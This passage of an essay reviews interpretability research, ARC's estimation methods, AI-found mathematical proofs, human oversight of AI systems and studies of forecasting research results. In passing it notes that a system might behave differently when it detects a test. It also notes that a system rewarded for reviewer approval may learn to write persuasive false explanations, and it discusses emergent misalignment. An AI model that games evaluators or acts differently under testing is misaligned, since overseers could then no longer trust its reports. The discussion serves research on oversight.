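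Emily Sullivan goes further in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), arguing that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a network is link uncertainty, not opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of independent evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. Sullivan contrasts this with a network that predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs. Its makers suggested a biological cause, but without better evidence for one, the predictions might have relied on grooming and other habits.

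Sullivan's argument is about using a classifier network to understand skin cancer, which is different from understanding the network. A hospital that wants to know when the network will fail also has to learn something about the network.

### Whether a network has to make sense to people

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability assume that people could understand a network's internal parts once they had found them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a network that has learned to generalise, and its weak form that they can understand most of it. The principle allows people as much time as they like, along with notes, computers and good teachers, so Halford's limit of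 about four variables does not refute it.

A table of thousands of pendulum positions can be compressed into an equation and a starting position. A network that does well on new data must also have learned some regularity, because memorised answers would not help. But people may not be able to understand that regularity, just as a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore allow for alien concepts, which affect a network's behaviour but have no effective translation into human terms.

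They offer no argument that the principle is true, and they leave others to define which intelligences it covers, so nobody can test it yet. If even the weak form is false, they say, researchers who hope to make AI safe through mechanistic interpretability should consider working on something else, and people may live in a world built on knowledge that no human has. Even if the weak form is true, some worries would remain. If people understand a network's behaviour in 99 per cent of cases and it answers a million requests a day, 10,000 answers a day are left unexplained, and the dangerous ones may be among them.

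Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanations must leave out more as models grow, because too much information overwhelms people and this limits how long a useful explanation can be. In a 500-word explanation of a network with a billion weights, each word has to cover two million weights. For Kimi K3, each word would have to cover 5.6 billion. But a complete explanation need not grow with the number of weights if one rule covers them all, as with the million-item shopping bill. Sarkar's arithmetic is a problem only if the extra weights do new things, which in a large language model they probably do to some extent.

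### Understanding the recipe instead of the weights

A few screens of code can define and train a network that recognises objects, and students learn to understand that code. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell from inspecting them how it distinguishes a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, conclude that researchers should concentrate on the short parts: the objective, the architecture, the learning rule and a description of where the data came from.

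They argue that most of what a network learns can't be shortened much. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. No such short set of rules is known for Go. Counting only games of 800 moves, with 100 reasonable choices at each move, gives 10^1600 games, and a rule that eliminated half of them would leave 5 × 10^1599. Much everyday knowledge also consists of separate facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, but nobody could work these facts out from a general principle.

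The best evidence for this approach is that it already works. The papers that introduced the image classifier AlexNet and the Go program AlphaGo describe recipes that other researchers have used to build new networks for new tasks. Someone who had only AlexNet's weights and did not know how training works could do little except classify the same kinds of image. Research on aggregate laws, such as those relating loss to computation, extends this kind of understanding.

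Lillicrap and Kording are sceptical of the comparison with gases that inspires such research. Writing about the brain, they point out that molecules are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry memories from birth onwards. A trained network's weights also store specific things learned from the data. This is a good reason to doubt that a few averages can explain how a network recognises a balloon. The objection doesn't apply to a law that predicts the loss, because such a law doesn't describe what the weights contain.

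The weak point of the approach is the training text, which is part of the recipe but too long for anyone to read. Sarkar calculates that 1,000 people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the roughly 245 billion words used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Knowing the recipe also reveals little about any one network. The bank, for example, can understand gradient descent perfectly and still not know whether its own network uses postcodes.

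### Explanations judged by what one can calculate from them

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists as open questions what it means to understand a network mechanistically and whether several descriptions of one behaviour could all be acceptable. Some researchers avoid these questions by treating an explanation as a tool for calculating something about the network. They judge the explanation by how well it does this, whether or not anybody finds it readable.

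In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove that a network is accurate. They trained 151 small networks, each with a different random seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

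The researchers worked out the network's method by inspecting its weights. The network gives each of the four numbers a share of its attention and copies the numbers out in proportion to those shares. Attention rises about 3.4 times for each step up in size, so if 40 and 30 both appear, 40 gets about 230,000 times as much attention as 30. The hardest inputs are those like 39, 39, 39, 40, where the correct answer gets only about 53 per cent of the attention.

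One can prove how accurate a network is without understanding it, by running it on every input. Here that took about 2^47 arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion. Gross and colleagues used the explanation to treat the parts of the network separately and check far fewer inputs, assuming the worst case for the order of the numbers. The resulting proof took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. A proof that relied on more of the explanation took two million operations but guaranteed only 70.2 per cent.

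The guarantees weaken because a proof has to allow for all the small unexplained terms pushing the answer the wrong way, like the aligned changes in an adversarial attack, even though they may mostly cancel in practice. In a network with many layers, these allowances compound until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues regard these structureless errors as the main obstacle to using the method.

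A compact proof still gives researchers a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for any causal explanation, however people found it, because more accurate explanations lead to tighter guarantees and simpler ones lead to shorter proofs. The prime-number theory of grokking would score badly, since nobody could use a count of primes to guarantee anything about a network's answers.

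The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, no longer demands proof. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. Mathematicians expect each digit to appear equally often in π, and the trillions of digits computed so far are consistent with this, but a proof has long seemed out of reach. ARC's researchers therefore assume a lack of structure until somebody points some out.

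The idea comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). Suppose two units in a network are each active on half of all inputs. The default estimate, which treats the units as independent, is that both are active at once on a quarter of inputs. If the weights show that the units receive nearly the same signals, the estimate rises towards a half. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can be wrong, but it does not require worst-case assumptions.

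The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges its estimates against random sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this as a more concrete goal than the centre's earlier ones. Even for a single unit, sampling can be less efficient than calculation. If the unit's weighted sum follows a standard bell curve and the unit replaces negative sums with zero, calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by sampling would take about 3,400 runs to get a typical error of 0.01.

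*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for whole networks with random weights. Each unit in a wide random network adds up many nearly independent contributions, so its sum nearly follows a bell curve. The algorithm never runs the network on an input. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average of each unit's sum and how the sums vary together. For more accuracy, it also tracks cumulants, which measure departures from the bell curve.

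Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof assumes that each unit applies a polynomial, but the tests used the ordinary rule of replacing negative sums with zero. In a network with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

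The results for rare events matter more for safety. If a network produces a disastrous output on one input in a million, an engineer who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing it. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method can sometimes estimate a probability that small to within 30 per cent, using about the same amount of computation.

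So far, though, this success is limited to untrained networks. Training creates the kind of structure that the method assumes is absent. ARC hopes to give the algorithm advice about which structure to track, updated at each training step, but has not yet shown how. On real hardware, the method also often takes longer than sampling, despite doing fewer operations. In 2026 ARC and the contest organiser AIcrowd launched a competition to improve estimates for random networks. In their announcement, they acknowledge that current methods break down as networks get deeper, and call trained networks "remarkably hard".

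The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how hard this is. Its networks learned simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with ten weights, ARC's researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights alone, very close to the measured rate. To test whether such an explanation is complete, they add up how surprising the facts it relies on are, in bits, and compare the total with the amount of selection that training could have supplied. A weight being positive, for example, counts as one bit, because it had an even chance of being negative. The whole explanation comes to about 40 bits, which training could plausibly account for, so no unexplained coincidence seems to remain.

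ARC's researchers think they also more or less understand a network with 32 weights. They failed with one that has 432 weights, and Kimi K3 has more than six billion times that many. In the 432-weight network, they found units that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest number with one entry left out, but they could not use these to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. They would regard such an estimate as a major breakthrough.

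ARC's long-term aim is for computers to find the explanations automatically, and it doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for this, since a person might never read them. *Returning to ARC*, written in 2026 by the centre's returning executive director, divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which the director thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, which the director rates at "less than 50-50". The essay puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. Because the director has chosen to lead the project, these estimates are unlikely to be too low.

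### Teaching people the machine's concepts

Researchers can try to expand what people can understand instead of accepting explanations that people can't read. A word such as "velocity" already does this by packing several variables into one chunk. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) want to create words for concepts that networks use and people don't. They argue that a good new word is general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

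As a demonstration, they taught a language model new words by adjusting only the numbers that represent those words. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. This shows that people can use a new word to control a model. But length and variety are already human concepts, so it doesn't show that people can learn a concept from the machine.

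Better evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then looked for concepts that people lacked. They searched the activations for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did, and if a second network could learn it from example positions.

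Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but that is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

This is the most direct support so far for Explanatory Optimism, but four people are too few to estimate the typical gain, and a player can improve on unusual positions just by practising them. A better score also doesn't prove that a grandmaster has learned the concept AlphaZero uses. Most importantly, the researchers discarded any concept that the second network could not learn. This was reasonable because they wanted something to teach, but it means the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge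 is alien. It does show that the world's best players, after decades of training, can learn some machine concepts.

### Leaving the understanding to AI systems

Lillicrap and Kording also raise the possibility that people may never understand a trained network but a more capable AI system might. People could then use the system's results without following its reasoning, as long as they could check the results. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, factoring 8,051 takes some effort, but it is easy to confirm by hand that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

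Mathematics became the main test of this idea in 2026. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, published by The Quantum Insider, reports that the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an unreleased AI model from Anthropic. Under the theorem, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about a body of data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs on most random inputs. If the quantum computer needs 20 reads, the ordinary one won't need anything like 2^20, or about a million.

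Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, has certified the proof. People still have to check that the statement given to Lean is the one they meant, but this is far less work than checking the argument. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists after whom the conjecture is named, adds in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. The certificate was enough to justify believing the theorem, but the experts' reading also gave people something they could reason with.

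Three weeks later Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect a network, such as a set of towns linked by roads. A standard method sorts the possible roads by cost, which takes about 20 comparisons per road for a million roads and about 30 for a billion. The new algorithm needs at most a fixed amount of work per road, however many there are, and makes no random choices. Computer scientists had sought such a method for decades. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes the paper's statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Khanna, Putterman and Song verified, simplified and clarified them.

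In both cases people ended up with an argument they could follow, which counts in favour of Explanatory Optimism. But two successes can't show how often this will happen, and a proof is easier to understand than a network. Each step in a proof follows from earlier ones, and its author can shorten it or divide it into lemmas. The experts who understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof didn't come to understand the model that found it, and they didn't need to, because Lean checks only the proof.

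Many mathematicians think that checked results are not enough. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they say that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They believe that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because the mathematician who solved it could usually explain the solution and apply its ideas elsewhere, but now a company can have the solution before anybody understands it.

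Someone who only wants to use a theorem loses little by not understanding its proof. An engineer, for example, can use the spanning-tree algorithm without knowing why it is correct. For the signatories, though, the main benefit comes later, when somebody spends weeks studying the proof and sees what else it makes possible. If AI systems produce important proofs faster than experts can study them, mathematics will accumulate results that are certain but that nobody can build on unaided.

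### Illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett object to the wider use of AI in science. They warn that scientists may come to produce more while understanding less, and may not notice. People easily mistake knowledge they have access to for knowledge they have. In well-known experiments, participants thought they knew how a zip works until they tried to explain it. A scientist with an accurate AI model of a phenomenon could likewise overestimate their own understanding of it.

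Messeri and Crockett also worry that scientists will favour the questions that AI tools handle well while believing they are exploring every question worth asking. If most laboratories use the same few tools, nobody may be left to notice what the tools miss.

This warning comes from psychology and the social study of science, not from measurements of laboratories that use AI. A fairly easy safeguard is to ask scientists to explain the result or predict a new case without the tool. Khanna and his colleagues could hardly have simplified the AI's ideas without understanding them to some degree.

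The objection applies at least as strongly to explanations that do fit in a human mind. A neat story about why a method works makes people feel they understand it whether or not the story is true, as the prime-number theory showed. A guarantee of 70.2 per cent is less satisfying, but people are unlikely to overestimate how much it tells them.

### What the people in charge need to know

Laws and safety rules often rely on a person to supervise an AI system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people overseeing high-risk systems to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of those systems and be able to intervene. Kästner and Crook argue that this requires understanding how the whole trained system works, because nobody can test every input.

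Their example is CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. Researchers who examined the inside of the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. An airport that used a similar network to look for weapons would want to know about this weakness before a passenger could exploit it.

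A formal guarantee covers only the inputs and failures that somebody thought to specify. This is a problem for a defender of formal explanations who might reply that the airport needs a guarantee rather than a description of units. Gross and colleagues could cover every possible input because there were only 16.8 million of them and because "output the largest number" has an exact definition. The airport would have learned nothing about labels stuck on apples from a proof that CLIP is accurate on ordinary photographs. Someone who knew about the units that respond to both pictures and words could have thought of the labels.

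However, the supervisor doesn't need to understand every weight. The discovery about CLIP fits in a sentence and is useful even though most of the network remains unexplained. Supervision therefore seems to require a person to have some understanding of where a system is likely to fail, while calculations that nobody reads can do much of the rest.

### Checking without a proof checker

A proof checker like Lean can't verify most of what people want to know about a network. There is no formal definition of an honest answer or a good explanation, so a person or another AI system has to judge, and either can make mistakes.

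Suppose an AI system offers 100 explanations of a network's behaviour, of which 20 are true. A careful reviewer accepts 95 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. The reviewer then accepts 19 true explanations and eight false ones, so about 30 per cent of the accepted explanations are wrong. Retrying increases the risk of error. If the system writes 20 versions of a false explanation, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being accepted, the chance that the reviewer accepts at least one is 88 per cent. Retrying does no harm with Lean, because a false theorem remains unprovable however many attempts the system makes. A system trained to win the reviewer's approval may also learn to write more convincing explanations that are no more likely to be true.

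Experiments can replace some of the missing proof. If an AI system's explanation is that a network relies on the background to recognise cows, a researcher can paste cows onto beaches and count the network's errors. If the explanation is about why a training method works, the researcher can test its prediction for a new run. The researcher doesn't need to find the explanation intuitive or even understand it fully. But each experiment tests only the cases it includes, and a powerful system might behave differently when it detects a test. Experiments also take time and computation, so researchers still need a way to decide which explanations to test.

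## Can researchers predict experiments before they are run?

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out can skip it and use the computing time for one whose result is in doubt. Forecasts are also the most direct test of intuition, because nobody can adjust a forecast to fit a result that isn't known yet.

If Kahneman and Klein are right that skilled intuition needs a regular environment and long practice with quick, clear feedback, some researchers should be good at predicting experiments. Someone who trains small networks for ten minutes at a time can see almost 50 results in a working day, while someone whose runs take three weeks sees about 17 in a year. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Research Preference Models* that a change to the code in frontier research can be quick to write but take days of computing, or far more, to test. Experts are therefore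 likely to predict well on small, familiar experiments and badly on those that are rare, novel or need a lot of computing.

### Judgement with fast feedback

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came closest to testing the favourable case. Its 24 experts worked on eight research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data, with at least two experts per problem. An expert described an experiment in words, an AI program coded it, ran it and reported the result, and the expert then designed the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single processor, and scoring a result typically took less than ten minutes.

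The best expert attempts reached the same score as o1, a model from 2024, in about 7 per cent of the computing time, or under three hours instead of 40. In their first experiment, the strongest experts measured how much results varied from run to run, a habit learned through practice, and they later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, one of the best models tested, rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. Even so, the top model, Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

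People in this test saw a result after every experiment, so their scores reflect both how well they predicted results and how well they interpreted them. The test also provides little evidence about novel ideas, because 20 per cent of the experts' final submissions followed an existing recipe and 72 per cent combined published components with little change.

There is better evidence that small experiments form a regular environment, in which past results help predict new ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected records of 2,653 experiments from nine research settings and asked a language model to predict how much each proposed change would help. They scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. Across five settings, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the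 model could read records of earlier experiments in the same setting. The records helped more than longer reasoning in one setting, where a model scored 0.89 with the records and brief reasoning but 0.65 with long reasoning and no records.

Experience can also mislead when the setting changes. One proposed change in Wang and colleagues' tests was a variant of Muon, a training method. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple formula that averaged the most similar past cases predicted an improvement of 0.018 on the scale they used for loss. But the new setting already used Muon, and the change made the loss worse by 0.036. A language model given a description of the setting, but no records, predicted a worsening of 0.035. The value of the change depended on the rest of the training recipe, and an engineer who brings habits from one laboratory to another could easily make the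 same mistake as the formula.

These predictions came from a language model, so they show that someone could learn to predict such experiments, but not that researchers have learned to do so. The 2,653 experiments averaged about 65 processor-hours each, and few people see that many results from any one setting.

### Which of two ideas worked better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers in language processing to predict which of two methods had won on more benchmarks. Each pair of methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, came from a conference paper that had compared them on at least three benchmarks. The researchers read a summary of each method with the results left out. There were five researchers for each of five topics, and about two thirds had published on their topic.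 They judged 45 pairs and spent nine minutes on each judgement.

The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the score to 27 pairs, or 60.0 per cent. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It was right on 29 pairs, or 64.4 per cent.

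Forty-five pairs is a small sample. The standard error of a score near one half is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 45) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points, so the experts' true accuracy on pairs like these could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to just under two thirds. The trained model beat the best experts by only two pairs.

The figure for the best experts is also inflated, because Wen and colleagues picked them after scoring the answers. If five people tossed coins over nine pairs, the average number per topic, the luckiest would get about 69 per cent right, so a score of 60 per cent is no evidence of skill. The experts also showed little agreement beyond chance. Each agreed with the group's majority 75 per cent of the time, but coin-tossers in groups of five would do so 69 per cent of the time, since each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

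Two features of the test may have made the experts look worse than they are. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and their own model did much better on the full set of 1,585 pairs, scoring 77 per cent. Predictions also counted as correct only if they matched the original paper's result. Herrmann and colleagues argued that a paper's results usually favour the method it introduces, so an expert could be right about two methods and still be marked wrong.

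Wen and colleagues also looked at pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had lost. The experts often chose it anyway, which fits Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint that mathematics can make a weak case look strong. The trained model was less biased towards mathematical complexity. On the full set, it was right 80 per cent of the time when the more mathematical idea had won and 74 per cent when it had lost. Complexity seems to be a poor guide in general. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,438 pairs of programs written by AI systems for machine learning tasks. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8 per cent of the time, while the better of the two language models tested was right 61.5 per cent of the time.

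Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent on Wen and colleagues' full set. They conclude that models without this training do no better than guessing, but this may be too harsh. They showed the models each pair in both orders and gave credit only if both answers were correct. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, note that random guessing scores 25 per cent under this rule. A model that picked the same member of each pair in both orders, for reasons unrelated to quality, would score about 50 per cent. A score of 52 could therefore mean either no skill or moderate skill with a lot of inconsistency. The experts saw each pair only once, so their chance score was 50 per cent.

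A model tested on published pairs may already have seen the answers. Wen and colleagues therefore tested theirs on 33 pairs, each matching an unpublished idea with an existing method. Another project had already paid researchers to carry out the new ideas. The model was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6 per cent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

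### More pairs, but no people

Mule and colleagues built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and kept 869 of them for testing. One named benchmark decided the winner of each pair, rather than a majority of several. A model's answer counted as correct only if it picked the winner with the pair shown in both orders. A small model with eight billion weights scored 77.1 per cent after training on the other pairs, while GPT-5, which had no such training, scored 61.1 per cent.

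This is much stronger statistically than a test on 45 pairs, but weaker evidence of foresight. Wen and colleagues tested their model on pairs with at least one idea published after its general training data ended. Mule and colleagues drew their main training and test ideas from the same years, so the small model may have learned which kinds of method were winning at the time. Its score fell to 45.7 per cent on recent results from fields other than language processing, which is still well above 25 per cent but no better than GPT-5's. Mule and colleagues didn't test any people, so nobody knows whether experts would do better on these pairs than on Wen and colleagues' 45.

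Even modestly accurate predictions can save computing time. Foster and colleagues used a language model to choose experiments for an AI system that does machine learning research. At each step the system proposed 15 changes, and the model chose one to run in full. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the average score was 0.684 with random choice, 0.711 when the model used its judgement alone, and 0.729 when it could run small pilot experiments before choosing. Running every candidate and keeping the best would have given 0.748. The model therefore achieved about 40 per cent of the possible gain with judgement alone, and about 70 per cent with pilots.

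### Ratings before and after the work

Researchers more often have to judge whether an idea is worth months of work than which of two finished methods scored higher. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested that kind of judgement on 43 ideas, 19 written by experts and 24 by a language model. Reviewers first rated each idea from 1 to 10. Then 43 other researchers carried out one idea each, working for 103 hours on average, and a panel of 58 rated the finished projects. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether an idea came from an expert or the model.

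| Average rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas: effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas: effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas: overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas: overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas clearly higher than the human ideas before the experiments were run. Afterwards they rated the human ideas higher, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Ratings of the AI ideas had fallen much more than those of the human ideas, by a margin too large for chance to explain.

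The reviewers' average effectiveness rating for human ideas hardly changed after the work was done, but the ratings of individual ideas before and after had a correlation of only 0.02. For AI ideas the correlation was 0.17. The correlation for excitement about AI ideas was −0.32, so the ones that most excited reviewers tended to disappoint them more. With only 19 human ideas, the true correlation for effectiveness could be as high as about 0.45, and disagreement among reviewers lowers any correlation. The study therefore found very little foresight, though it can't rule out some.

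The reviewers' comments help explain why. Before the experiments were run, many reviewers assumed the method would work and rated how interesting that would be. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." Once they had results, they looked at whether the method beat simple alternatives, what resources it needed and whether the experiments were sound. The researchers also had to scale back six of the AI ideas, replacing the planned human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

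All 43 ideas were about prompting, which means changing the instructions given to a language model without retraining it. Prompting experiments are common and take few resources, so researchers should get better feedback from them than from most experiments in the field. The reviewers' poor record is therefore discouraging for harder subjects, though Si and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to projects with large-scale training.

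### Forecasting a surprise

Training a language model further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, credit Betley and colleagues with first demonstrating it in 2025. Before publication, Betley and colleagues had researchers rate how surprising the results would be.

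Ratings of surprise are weak evidence about foresight. Someone who calls a result obvious after seeing it might not have predicted it, and someone who calls it surprising may never have considered the question. A survey can reduce this problem by mixing real results with invented ones, without telling respondents which are real. Asking for a probability before the experiment and scoring it afterwards is better still.

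The correct forecast also depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 models with public weights showed it consistently across random seeds. A researcher who predicted no consistent effect would have been wrong about GPT-4o but right about ten of those 12 models. One dramatic result that nobody foresaw may therefore be weaker evidence about researchers' intuition than it seems.

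In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems, rather than human researchers, could predict experiments. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would make a fault, such as flattery, clearly more common. They measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where this happened than to one where it did not, so random guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that read a sample of the dataset scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

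A simple statistical formula scored 0.80. It combined four numbers:

- how often the fault had appeared in other training runs
- how strongly the dataset pushed towards that fault
- how strongly it pushed towards any fault
- how often the model already showed the fault before training

The formula still relied on some judgement, because a language model had to read the dataset to supply the middle two numbers. But it combined the numbers better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four, it ranked the cases almost as well, at 0.785, but its probabilities were poor, with an average squared error of 0.206 against 0.134 for the formula. The fault appeared in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so answering "22 per cent" every time would have given a lower error than GPT-5.6 Sol's, at about 0.17.

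### Forecasts nobody has tested on people

In small studies confined to language processing, researchers did badly at picking which of two published methods performed better and at rating an idea's promise. They did well at choosing the next experiment in a series when results came back quickly. None of these studies tested whether they could predict the size of an effect or how a very large training run would behave. Companies can use scaling laws to calculate the expected loss of such a run, but this doesn't show whether anyone has good intuition about what the finished model will do.

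The most important gap is in the case where intuition should be best, when an engineer predicts the next result in a familiar series. Jaffe and Sherburn ran this test on language models. For each of 1,173 experiments, a model read the earlier experiments in the series and their scores, then predicted the next score. They divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. By running 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds, they estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the difference between these two errors.

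The same test could be given to the experts, who designed some of the experiments themselves. If they had written down a predicted score before each run, the comparison would have taken almost no extra work. Until somebody collects such predictions, we won't know whether an experienced engineer can predict a score more accurately than by repeating the last one.

Making predictions may also improve the research. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments, and it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop a run. This version used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary one. But the plausible range, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement, and the model also searched the literature more widely, so the predictions may not explain any gain.

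### Prediction without reasons

The models that forecast research ideas most accurately do not give reasons for their predictions. GPT-4.1 scored 77 per cent when Wen and colleagues trained it on the correct answers alone, but 48 per cent when they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering. Mule and colleagues got better results with reasoning, but one of their models stopped giving reasons partway through training and still scored 72.7 per cent. Their best model on Wen and colleagues' test set scored 67.5 per cent, but by then its reasons were often just a remark such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

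These models have something very like intuition, if intuition is a quick judgement drawn from experience without explicit calculation. A network does calculate, but nobody gave it a rule for turning a description into a winner, and it doesn't write one out. In this respect it resembles the nurses who could detect an infection before they could say how. Kahneman and Klein's advice to judge an intuition by where the forecaster learned it also applies here. The models learned from published benchmark results, mostly in a few fields, and the fall from 77.1 to 45.7 per cent on other fields suggests that much of their skill is limited to the fields they learned from.

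Wen and colleagues tried to find out which clues their system uses, since it gives no reasons for its predictions. They had a language model propose features that might be influencing the system's choices, such as a preference for specialised methods, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81 per cent of the time when the winning idea had the feature and 69 per cent when it did not. No single feature explained the system's success, but it tended to favour many of them, and Wen and colleagues say they can't rule out that it relies on clues unrelated to why a method works.

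## Do published explanations of training methods survive testing?

Papers that introduce a training method usually explain why it works, and other researchers then design new methods around the explanation. In a few well-known cases, researchers later ran experiments that could have contradicted the explanation. Two of the cases below date from 2018 and are no longer in dispute, while two others still are.

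### Batch normalisation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. It made networks train faster and more reliably, and within three years most deep learning models used it by default. For each unit, the method takes the values across the current batch of examples, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. If a unit's weighted sums for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the subtraction and division turn them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These normalised values would stay the same if an update to an earlier layer raised all four sums by 10.

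In a deep network, each layer has to learn from inputs whose distribution keeps changing, because the layers before it are learning too. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and proposed that batch normalisation helps by reducing it. If they were right, layers in normalised networks should receive noticeably steadier inputs, and making those inputs unsteady again should remove the benefit.

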